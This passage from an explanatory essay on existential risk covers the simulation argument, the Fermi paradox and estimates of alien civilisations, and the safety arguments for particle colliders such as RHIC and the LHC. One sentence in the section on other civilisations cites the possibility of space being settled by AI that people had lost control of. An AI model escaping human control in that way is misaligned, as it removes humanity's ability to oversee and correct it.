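where *f*ₚ is the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *n* is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The average number of people in a history cancels out, on the assumption that simulated histories are about as populous as real ones. Suppose only one civilisation in 1,000 becomes posthuman, and only one in 1,000 of those is interested, but each of these runs a billion simulations. The product is 1,000, so 99.9 per cent of people like us are in simulations.

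Because *n* could be so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The simulation argument doesn't establish which of the three alternatives is true. Bostrom suggested dividing credence roughly equally among them, and he later put the probability that we live in a simulation at about 20 per cent, according to Harris in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. If the first alternative is true, humanity will probably die out, collapse or stagnate before it can reach the largest futures in Newberry's table. If the third is true, someone may have a vast future, but we may not be part of the history that leads to it. The second is the most favourable to a vast future that we can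 influence, but it requires nearly all advanced civilisations to lose interest in their ancestors or to enforce a ban on simulating them.

The simulation argument assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences, as do the population estimates that include digital minds. Bostrom thinks a computer would only need to reproduce the brain's processes in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. If a simulated brain would not have experiences, we cannot be simulated people, but the population estimates must also exclude digital minds, so rejecting the assumption does not protect the largest estimates.

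Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the third alternative to "I am probably in a simulation", and he considers it much weaker than the one behind the doomsday argument. Under this principle, if 60 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, and you have no information about whether you carry it, your credence that you do should be 60 per cent. In the doomsday argument, by contrast, you treat yourself as a random person from all of history even though you know roughly when you were born.

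### Averaging over whether simulations exist

Some popular accounts turn the argument into a simple count. If there is one original reality and a billion simulated ones, the chance of being in the original is about one in a billion. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects that this count assumes that civilisations do run simulations. He combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever runs them, and gives it the same prior credence as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody runs them, we are certainly in the original. If somebody does, and there are *N* simulated realities, including simulations within simulations, our chance of being in the original is 1/(*N* + 1). The average is

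½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(*N* + 1).

With a billion simulations this is a hair above 50 per cent, and it never falls below it. (One sentence in Kipping's discussion puts the chance of being in the original *below* 50 per cent, which appears to be a slip.)

Kipping's figure of 50 per cent comes almost entirely from his choice of prior. If the prior is instead divided evenly between three alternatives, as Bostrom does, the same calculation gives about a one-third chance that we are in a simulation. Kipping is right that the simple count proves nothing until we know whether anyone runs simulations, but Bostrom had already included three alternatives for that reason. If we ever began running such simulations, the hypothesis that nobody does would be false, and Kipping's probability that we are not simulated would fall to nearly zero. Bostrom agrees that our running them would be strong evidence that we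 live in a simulation.

Kipping also assumes that our existence is equally probable on both hypotheses, which amounts to rejecting self-indication. If we accept self-indication, the odds of the hypothesis with a billion simulations rise by a factor of about a billion, and the chance that we are in the original falls to about two in a billion. Self-indication, which blocks the doomsday argument, therefore makes it nearly certain that we live in a simulation if we start with Kipping's even odds.

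Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that, if we are *not* in a simulation, there is a 1 per cent chance that our descendants will run a billion simulations of people in circumstances like ours for every original person. The expected ratio of simulated to original people is then 10 million to 1. Thomas proves that, given a suitable reference class, the odds that we are in a simulation must be at least as high as this expected ratio.

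Kipping avoids that result, but his approach has a drawback. On his numbers, learning that we were in the original reality would reduce our credence that anyone will ever run simulations from 50 per cent to about one in a billion. We would become almost certain that our descendants will never build such computers, or never use them this way, without having learned anything about computers or our descendants. This is the same kind of inference as Adam and Eve's. Thomas starts from a more believable assumption, although his conclusion may be no easier to believe.

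His argument also has a weak point, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. If we are in the original reality, we know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, whereas people in simulations only seem to know this, since few simulators would bother to actually create all of that. On some theories of evidence, we would then have evidence that simulated people lack, and the ratio of simulated to original people would no longer determine the odds that we are simulated. Thomas admits that the available replies are not as strong as he would like.

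### Short simulations and the far future

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, asks how these arguments should affect the choice between helping now and trying to improve the far future. By "future fanaticism" he means treating near-term effects as negligible beside far-future ones. He expects most simulations of our period to be short, because simulating a later civilisation with planet-sized computers would take planet-sized computers. In a short simulation, efforts to improve the far future fail, but feeding the hungry or preventing animal suffering still helps. If many simulations contain copies of you who make the same choice, that near-term help does good in all of them.

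His formula for the value of far-future work relative to near-term work is

*T* × *D*/(*E*/*N* + *F*).

Here *E* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, and *N* is the amount in the far future of an average civilisation, so *E*/*N* may be 10^-30 or less. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future than in the near term, since future experience may be more intense and easier to shape. *D* is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. *F* is the share of far-future experience that occurs in simulations of planets at our stage. Tomasik tentatively sets *T* at 10^4, *D* at 10^-3 and *F* at 10^-6, which makes far-future work 10 million times as valuable as near-term work. Without simulations, the figure would be 10^31.

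The reduction is enormous, but far-future work still comes out well ahead. With Tomasik's values for *T* and *D*, it would be about ten times as valuable as near-term work even if *F* were 1, the highest value a share can take. If influencing future experience matters no more than influencing present experience, so that *T* is 1, far-future work is still 1,000 times as valuable, and near-term work is more valuable only if *D* is below one in a million. Most of *D* reflects the danger that later generations will undo changes to humanity's values. Tomasik notes that preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this danger, and dropping that part of the discount raises the far-future advantage from a factor of 10 million to a billion.

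All of these figures take *F* as known. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that *F* is 10^-6 and a 99 per cent chance that nobody simulates our period. Tomasik recommends adding up the effects of all your copies. The possible simulations contain so many copies that even a 1 per cent chance of them strongly affects the result, and on this method far-future work is a billion times as valuable as near-term work. Someone who counts only one person's effects, and weighs the hypotheses as Kipping does, remains 99 per cent confident of being an original person with a vast future ahead. For them the simulation argument barely changes the ratio, which stays near 10^31.

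Self-indication gives the same answer as Tomasik's method because both give more weight to a hypothesis with more copies of you. A person who accepts self-indication therefore avoids the doomsday argument but has to accept Tomasik's reduction. A person who accepts self-sampling with all humans as the reference class largely avoids Tomasik's reduction but faces the doomsday argument, which has a larger effect and was enough to make the fund choose vaccines.

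You can avoid both by rejecting self-indication and sampling only from people whose evidence is identical to yours. Everyone in that class has your birth rank, so the doomsday shift disappears, and extra copies of you don't make a hypothesis more probable. But this rule has trouble with ordinary evidence. Suppose one theory implies that everybody sees what you see, and another implies that only one person in a trillion does. As long as each theory guarantees that someone has your evidence, your evidence supports them equally under this rule.

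Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, doubts that a correct rule exists. She argues that reason never compels us to adopt particular credences about which observer we are, as opposed to what the world contains. She draws partly on Bertrand's paradox, in which spreading credence evenly gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Bostrom thinks his principle is immune because it applies only to the question of which observer you are, but observers can be counted in more than one way. Suppose 1,000 simulated people each exist for a day and one original person lives for 80 years. The odds are 1,000 to 1 that you are simulated if we count people, but about 29 to 1 that you are not if we count days of experience, as Thomas does.

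Adlam also argues that, for practical purposes, credences of this kind just express what a person is trying to achieve. That fits the two answers to Tomasik's question. Someone who wants the best total result from all their copies gets a billion, and someone who cares about what this one person brings about gets 10^31, even though they agree on the probability that anyone will run simulations.

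## Whether other civilisations exist

Human extinction would forfeit less value if other civilisations settled space in our place and created value there. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that other spacefaring civilisations would take at least 84 per cent of the resources our descendants would have used. At 84 per cent, our extinction would forfeit 16 per cent of the value if they created as much with those resources as we would, 58 per cent if they created half as much, and all of it if they created none. They could also make things worse. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* says that space might instead be settled by another species from Earth, extraterrestrials or AI that people had lost control of, and argues that this may be worse in expectation than settlement by our descendants.

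### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one would produce many civilisations. Most estimates put the time settlers would need to fill the galaxy at around ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age. Yet nobody has found any sign of other civilisations. This conflict is known as the Fermi paradox, although according to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, Fermi never made the argument.

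Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with Frank Drake's equation, which multiplies seven numbers: the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, the share of stars with planets, the average number of habitable planets around each star with planets, the share of habitable planets where life arises, the share of those where intelligence evolves, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. The product of the first six is the rate at which detectable civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by the seventh gives *N*, the number of detectable civilisations at any one time. If one appears every thousand years and each stays detectable for ten thousand years, *N* is ten.

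Published estimates of *N* run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Nearly all use a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this practice creates the paradox.

Sandberg and colleagues show why with an invented example. The chance of a civilisation around any given star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10^-44. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45 per cent of the resulting galaxies were empty.

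The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few galaxies with thousands of civilisations (up to 51,200, if every factor is 0.2) raise the average, while half have an expected number below about nine. A few low factors are enough to make a galaxy almost certainly empty. Someone who knows this little about the factors should therefore not be very surprised to see no sign of other civilisations.

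### Two hundred orders of magnitude

Sandberg and colleagues chose the following ranges for the real equation. They treated each order of magnitude within a range as equally probable, except in the row for life.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Origins of life per habitable planet | Median 1, standard deviation 50 orders of magnitude |
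| Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The row for life covers about 200 orders of magnitude within two standard deviations of the median. Nobody knows how life began, what volume of suitable chemicals it needed or how often the decisive reaction happens. Sandberg and colleagues show how slow chance could be by citing a model in which a protein finds its folded shape by random search. In that model, a moderate-sized protein would take more than 10^200 times the present age of the universe to fold. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but evolution could not speed up the chemistry that preceded life.

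With these ranges, the mean of *N* is 27 million but the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. When Sandberg and colleagues instead mixed other researchers' published guesses for each factor, these probabilities were 30 and 10 per cent.

All of these figures leave out the fact that we have seen no other civilisations. Including it raises them, by an amount that depends on what one thinks we have observed.

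| What we have observed | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| None using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that we would recognise settlers or what they left behind. If, before looking, we had a 20 per cent credence that we would miss them completely, seeing nothing would also raise that credence, and the two figures in the last row would fall to about 83 and 68 per cent.

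Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves before they can reach us, so it gives very little reason for pessimism about our own future. Updating with Bayes' theorem changes the estimate of the most uncertain factor most, and here that factor is the origin of life. The observations in the table lower the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lower the median estimate for the lifespan of civilisations by a factor of about two at most.

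### Whether the range for life is too wide

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, Fodor objects that multiplying many uncertain numbers, most of which cannot exceed one, biases the result towards an empty universe. A commenter replied that multiplying probabilities introduces no bias, and the invented example supports this, since its average stays at 100. Fodor argues more convincingly that the result comes largely from the unusual treatment of life, and that other reasonable choices do not dissolve the paradox.

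Sandberg and colleagues answer that moving the median up by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference. This is true only because the distribution is so wide. If its standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would still be about 30 per cent, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall below 1 per cent. The protein calculation shows how rare life would be if nothing guided the chemistry. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that something guided it, and that life is common as a result, should put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at no more than 10 per cent.

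A narrow distribution can be just as hard to defend. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95 per cent confidence that life arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces this confidence to their starting assumption that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. That assumption is less neutral than it sounds, because it gives only a 10^-50 chance that the probability is below 10^-50, as *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) points out. Spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude gives such small values more weight, but it still requires choosing where the range ends.

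Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposes an even wider distribution. Lacki argues that if intelligence might be unimaginably rare, so might travel between stars, in which case we can infer little from an empty sky about how common intelligence is. This problem also affects Sandberg and colleagues, who let the share of species that become detectable vary by only two orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that their reassuring conclusion about human survival could change if that share were radically uncertain.

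### Civilisations that expand quickly

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) instead start by asking why we are here so soon. They assume that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* such steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 2^*n*. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has a million times the chance. Since 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, most advanced life should appear long after today.

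Their explanation is a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand steadily in all directions, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no newcomer can find itself in empty space, so any species that does must be early. The model has three parameters:

- The number of hard steps. If *n* steps succeed within a fixed period, they and the time left over divide it into *n* + 1 parts that are equal on average, however difficult each step is. The Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years that remain suggest 3.9 steps, and the 0.4 billion before life appeared suggest 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6, with a range of 3 to 12.
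- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear. They treat today's date as a random draw from all the dates on which such civilisations begin.
- The speed of expansion. Slow civilisations would be visible across large areas of the sky long before they arrived, and we see none. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see one coming. The empty sky counts heavily against speeds below a third of the speed of light, and they settle on more than half.

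"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The estimates depend on the puzzle being real. If planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of flares, then we are much less early and need no deadline to explain our timing. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like the Earth's. They may be right, but nobody has found life that took a different one. The second parameter also relies on a form of self-sampling, the assumption that we are typical of some group of observers. Here the group is the founders of grabby civilisations, and we may never found one.

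The model implies that we should expect to find quiet civilisations in our galaxy only if very few civilisations ever become grabby. If one civilisation in *R* becomes grabby and the rest last a million years, *R* must exceed about 10,000 for us to expect that at least one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, and 10 million for us to expect one there now. But 1/*R* is also our own chance of becoming grabby, if we are typical. Detecting radio signals from many civilisations in our galaxy would therefore suggest that civilisations like ours almost never spread, either because they die out or because they stay where they began.

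### What others would take over

On this model, each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts about 20 billion within our reach, so our descendants would get between one in 200,000 and one in 700 of them. If humanity died out, neighbouring civilisations would settle the galaxies our descendants would have taken. They would reach an empty Earth in some 400 million to 4 billion years, roughly twice as long as they would take to meet settlers coming the other way.

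Tarsney treats such an arrival as a nullifying event, which ends the difference humanity's survival makes. It would come too late to affect his more modest results, since 99 per cent of the value behind the safety grant's 47.4 units comes within 5.6 million years. It would affect Newberry's largest futures much more, because in them people live in the Milky Way for ten trillion years. If others arrived after 4 billion years and used the galaxy as well as we would have, our extinction would leave it unused for only the first 0.04 per cent of that time. In the version without digital minds, the loss would fall from 10^36 lives to about 4 × 10^32.

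Other civilisations would also limit how much space we could occupy if we survive. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much space a young species could expect to occupy if, as it starts to expand, it sees another civilisation starting too. Because the light took so long to arrive, the other civilisation is already much larger than it looks. If it began 3 billion light years away and both expand at half the speed of light, then under his formula the newcomer gets 35 per cent of the volume it would otherwise have had. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it gets 6 per cent.

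### From an empty sky to human survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use a similar model to draw a conclusion about humanity. In their model, *γ* is the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear, *q* is the fraction of these that expand between galaxies, and *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of the universe still empty today is *e*^(–*γqv*³*s*), where *s* is a constant that depends on cosmology and the history of planet formation.

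They then adopt self-indication, which favours hypotheses under which more observers exist in our situation. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to *γ* times the empty share. Because the rate is so uncertain, their prior treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, which makes it proportional to 1/*γ*. Adding up over all rates gives

∫ *γ* × *e*^(–*γqv*³*s*) × (1/*γ*) d*γ* = 1/(*qv*³*s*).

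Whatever their prior beliefs, someone should therefore divide their credence in each value of *q* by *q*, and their credence in each speed *v* by *v*³, then rescale each set of results to add up to one. Someone who thought maximum speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely becomes 99.9 per cent sure of the lower. Someone who thought it equally likely that a civilisation like ours has a 50 per cent or a 0.5 per cent chance of expanding becomes 99 per cent sure of the lower figure, and their average estimate falls from about 25 per cent to 1 per cent. Both changes favour values that leave more room for species like us, because slow or rare expansion keeps more of the universe empty.

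A search that finds nobody affects the two estimates differently. Slow civilisations are visible for a long time before they arrive, so a complete search with no detections exactly cancels the shift towards low speeds. An incomplete search can still cancel most of it. If the search would have caught only one expanding civilisation in ten, the odds in favour of the lower speed drop from 729:1 to about 7.5:1. But the search does not change the estimate of *q*. It shows that expanding civilisations are rare, which could be because few species reach our stage or because few of those that do go on to expand, and self-indication makes the second explanation more likely. Only starting to expand would restore the original estimate of *q*. Olson and Ord add that the lower estimate cannot reflect only harmless reasons for not expanding. If *q* is the product of several independent chances, such as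 surviving and then wanting to expand, each of them shifts in the same way.

This contradicts Sandberg and colleagues' reassuring conclusion that the obstacle probably lies behind us, in the origin of life. Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting observers. Sandberg and colleagues give no extra credence to universes with more civilisations like ours. Self-indication raises a universe's credence in proportion to the number of such civilisations, which counts heavily against life being rare. Without self-indication, the shift nearly disappears. If we consider only how likely a given region is to be still empty, and let the rate range down to 10^-100, the speed of 0.1 gains only about 3 per cent on the speed of 0.9.

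Olson and Ord propose testing their reasoning with spacecraft. If they are right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a probe at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties. Easy success would discredit their predictions about both speed and survival. The test works only if astronomers have not already searched well enough to cancel the prediction about speed, and Olson and Ord leave open how much existing observations would have detected. Hanson and colleagues assume that we would have noticed grabby civilisations almost anywhere in the visible sky. If so, the test no longer works, but the pessimism about survival remains.

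### What searches can distinguish

A civilisation that collected much of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off the energy as heat, making the galaxy dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in the infrared. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) examined 19,617 galaxies using data from an infrared space telescope. They calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about one galaxy in 6,200 converts starlight equal to at least 21 per cent of the Milky Way's output into heat at roughly room temperature (about 300 kelvin).

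Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object that this method can limit how common such civilisations are but could never find one. It counts all of a galaxy's light at the relevant wavelengths as possible waste heat, without subtracting what stars and dust produce. It also leaves out galaxies whose colours suggest bursts of star formation or active black holes, though these might include a real case. They instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each of 129 galaxies, and tested their method by adding artificial waste heat to the data. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, they could detect a civilisation using as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. They found none, which limits civilisations that use a quarter of the starlight to fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies. Their search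 is more sensitive than that of Huang and colleagues, but its small sample makes the limit over 150 times weaker.

Neither result does much to distinguish the models. Astronomers should find nothing at any distance if life is as rare as Sandberg and colleagues think it may be, and nothing nearby if Hanson and colleagues are right. The galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied are typically about 275 million light years away, and settlers who left one of them at half the speed of light would get here 275 million years after the first light from their expansion. We would be lucky to observe them in that interval. Slower expansion, which self-indication favours before any search results are considered, would be easier to see, but a thorough test would have to cover galaxies billions of light years away. The nearby searches do count against a universe in which galaxy-wide industry is common.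 *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that galaxy-wide civilisations may typically concentrate in one place instead of spreading out, though the searches would also find nothing if there were no such civilisations.

Other civilisations might also be too cold for these infrared searches to detect. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation limited mainly by its total supply of energy would run its computers at very low temperatures, and that its waste heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths. According to Curtis and colleagues, an earlier search of about three million galaxies found none surrounded by a screen barely warmer than space, but it could detect only galaxies that were completely enclosed.

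*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further, proposing that machines could spread between the stars without using enough energy for us to notice. In that case the empty sky would be weak evidence of how fast anyone is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of the speed would no longer hold, and suggest looking for faint circular borders between altered and untouched regions. The 2026 paper recommends searching the Solar System for artefacts, including in existing photographs of the Moon. Quiet settlers could take over the space we left as completely as loud ones, and a search for waste heat would miss them.

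## When the physics itself may be wrong

A search for waste heat assumes that a civilisation must give off the energy it uses, which hardly any physicist doubts. Other judgements about existential risk depend on less secure physics. When a laboratory builds a more powerful particle collider, physicists argue that it cannot destroy the Earth, and most of the remaining risk is that their argument is wrong. Doubt about a theory can also raise hopes, since someone who thinks quantum theory is incomplete may expect its replacement to make new technology possible.

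### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had speculated that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, a small lump of this matter, called a strangelet, might turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

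Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a collision to start turning ordinary matter into strange matter. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) must survive long enough to have an effect, a collision must be able to produce one, and that strangelet must be negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues think each condition is unlikely on theoretical grounds, and they add evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays hit iron on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10^28 times since the Moon formed. RHIC's planned ten-year run would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions. If collisions like these made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

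The comparison is imperfect because those lunar collisions have less energy than RHIC's, and nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas head-on collisions in a collider could leave one almost still. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument still doesn't rule out a strangelet that lasted only a little over a ten-millionth of a second, because it would decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues reply that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor assumptions about physics, and they rely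 mainly on theory.

### What a small bound permits

The first version of the Brookhaven review implied that the probability of catastrophe over ten years was below 2 × 10^-10, 2 × 10^-5 or 10^-4, depending on the assumptions about strangelets. The review said the two weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) argues that a bound must be weighed against the number of people at risk, then about six billion. A probability of 2 × 10^-5 would mean 120,000 expected deaths. Even the bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10^-8, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. After he criticised the first version, the Brookhaven physicists refined their calculation, which made the bounds ten times tighter, and withdrew the comforting descriptions.

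All these figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be zero. Kent argues that a bound is reassuring by itself only if we would go ahead knowing the risk was exactly that high.

The Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment supports only a bound of 10^-4 on the probability of catastrophe at RHIC. On the review's most pessimistic assumptions, if catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. If the probability were 10^-4, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of making none. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

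Kent also compares the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an event that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. The same standard applied to everyone alive would limit the risk of catastrophe to about 10^-15 per year. If we also count future lives, and assume that ten billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives and the limit would become 10^-22 per year.

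Kent calls this a crude calculation, and it assumes that humanity will last the whole billion years. If we could expect only five more centuries, as we would with a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, a probability of 2 × 10^-5 would mean an expected loss of about a million lives, compared with two trillion over the billion years. Kent's objection to the Brookhaven bounds doesn't depend on either figure, because the expected deaths of 120,000 people already alive are enough to support it.

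### If the safety argument contains a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the calculation is right*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound and P(*X*|not *A*) its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*).

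Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 1 in 10,000. The total is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-4 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-7.

This total is about a hundred times the report's own figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the second term. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for the chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, which gives a total of about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's own figure smaller would hardly lower the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was below 10^-40. Replacing 10^-9 with 10^-40 in the formula still gives a total of about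 10^-7.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk extremely low, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value would be higher. Their method also applies to their own paper. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that a report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, would still put the risk at about one in ten million on their figures.

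### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not *A*), Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which papers are retracted. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted, but they acknowledge that the hard sciences may have a lower rate of flawed papers.

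Ord and colleagues also consider errors in calculations, models and theories separately. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them, and from this Ord and colleagues infer that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. The argument from Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. A model can fail even when the underlying theory is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, as nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

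These rates measure how often experts make mistakes, not how often a mistake changes the conclusion. Kent's 2003 paper misstated the review's weakest bound by a factor of two. He corrected the figure in 2015 and noted that the error didn't affect his argument. If "flawed" includes slips like that, P(not *A*) is fairly high, but P(*X*|not *A*) is low because most such flaws don't affect the conclusion about the danger. If "flawed" means that the conclusion is unsupported, P(not *A*) is lower and P(*X*|not *A*) is higher. The calculation goes wrong if the two probabilities use different definitions.

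Ord and colleagues think the RHIC safety case had a serious flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), after the collider had run for five years. Observers can live only where no such catastrophe has yet happened, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. The Moon's survival is stronger evidence, since we might well have lived to see it destroyed. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light without warning.

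Tegmark and Bostrom offer a replacement argument. If natural catastrophes often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached them. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They combine this with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as a collider to trigger such a catastrophe, and put the collider's risk below 10^-12 per year.

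In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputes the repair. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so such catastrophes would not make observers' planets any older, and the date of Earth's formation is not evidence about how often they happen. He is right about strangelets, but vacuum decay would also prevent later planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the date chiefly for vacuum decay. His stronger objection is that, on the review's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions are only ten times as likely as a collider to cause a disaster. The bound would then be 10^-10, and nobody has shown that the probability of those assumptions is anywhere near as low as 10^-12.

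### Later safety analyses

CERN commissioned a new review before starting the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. They also had several years of results from RHIC. Particles emerge from its collisions at an effective temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees, while a few tens of billions of degrees would be enough to break up a strangelet. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in mass to iron, and the speeds of the resulting particles supported the earlier review's assumption about the Moon. These results reduce the chance of a flaw in the strangelet argument more than repeating the old calculation could have.

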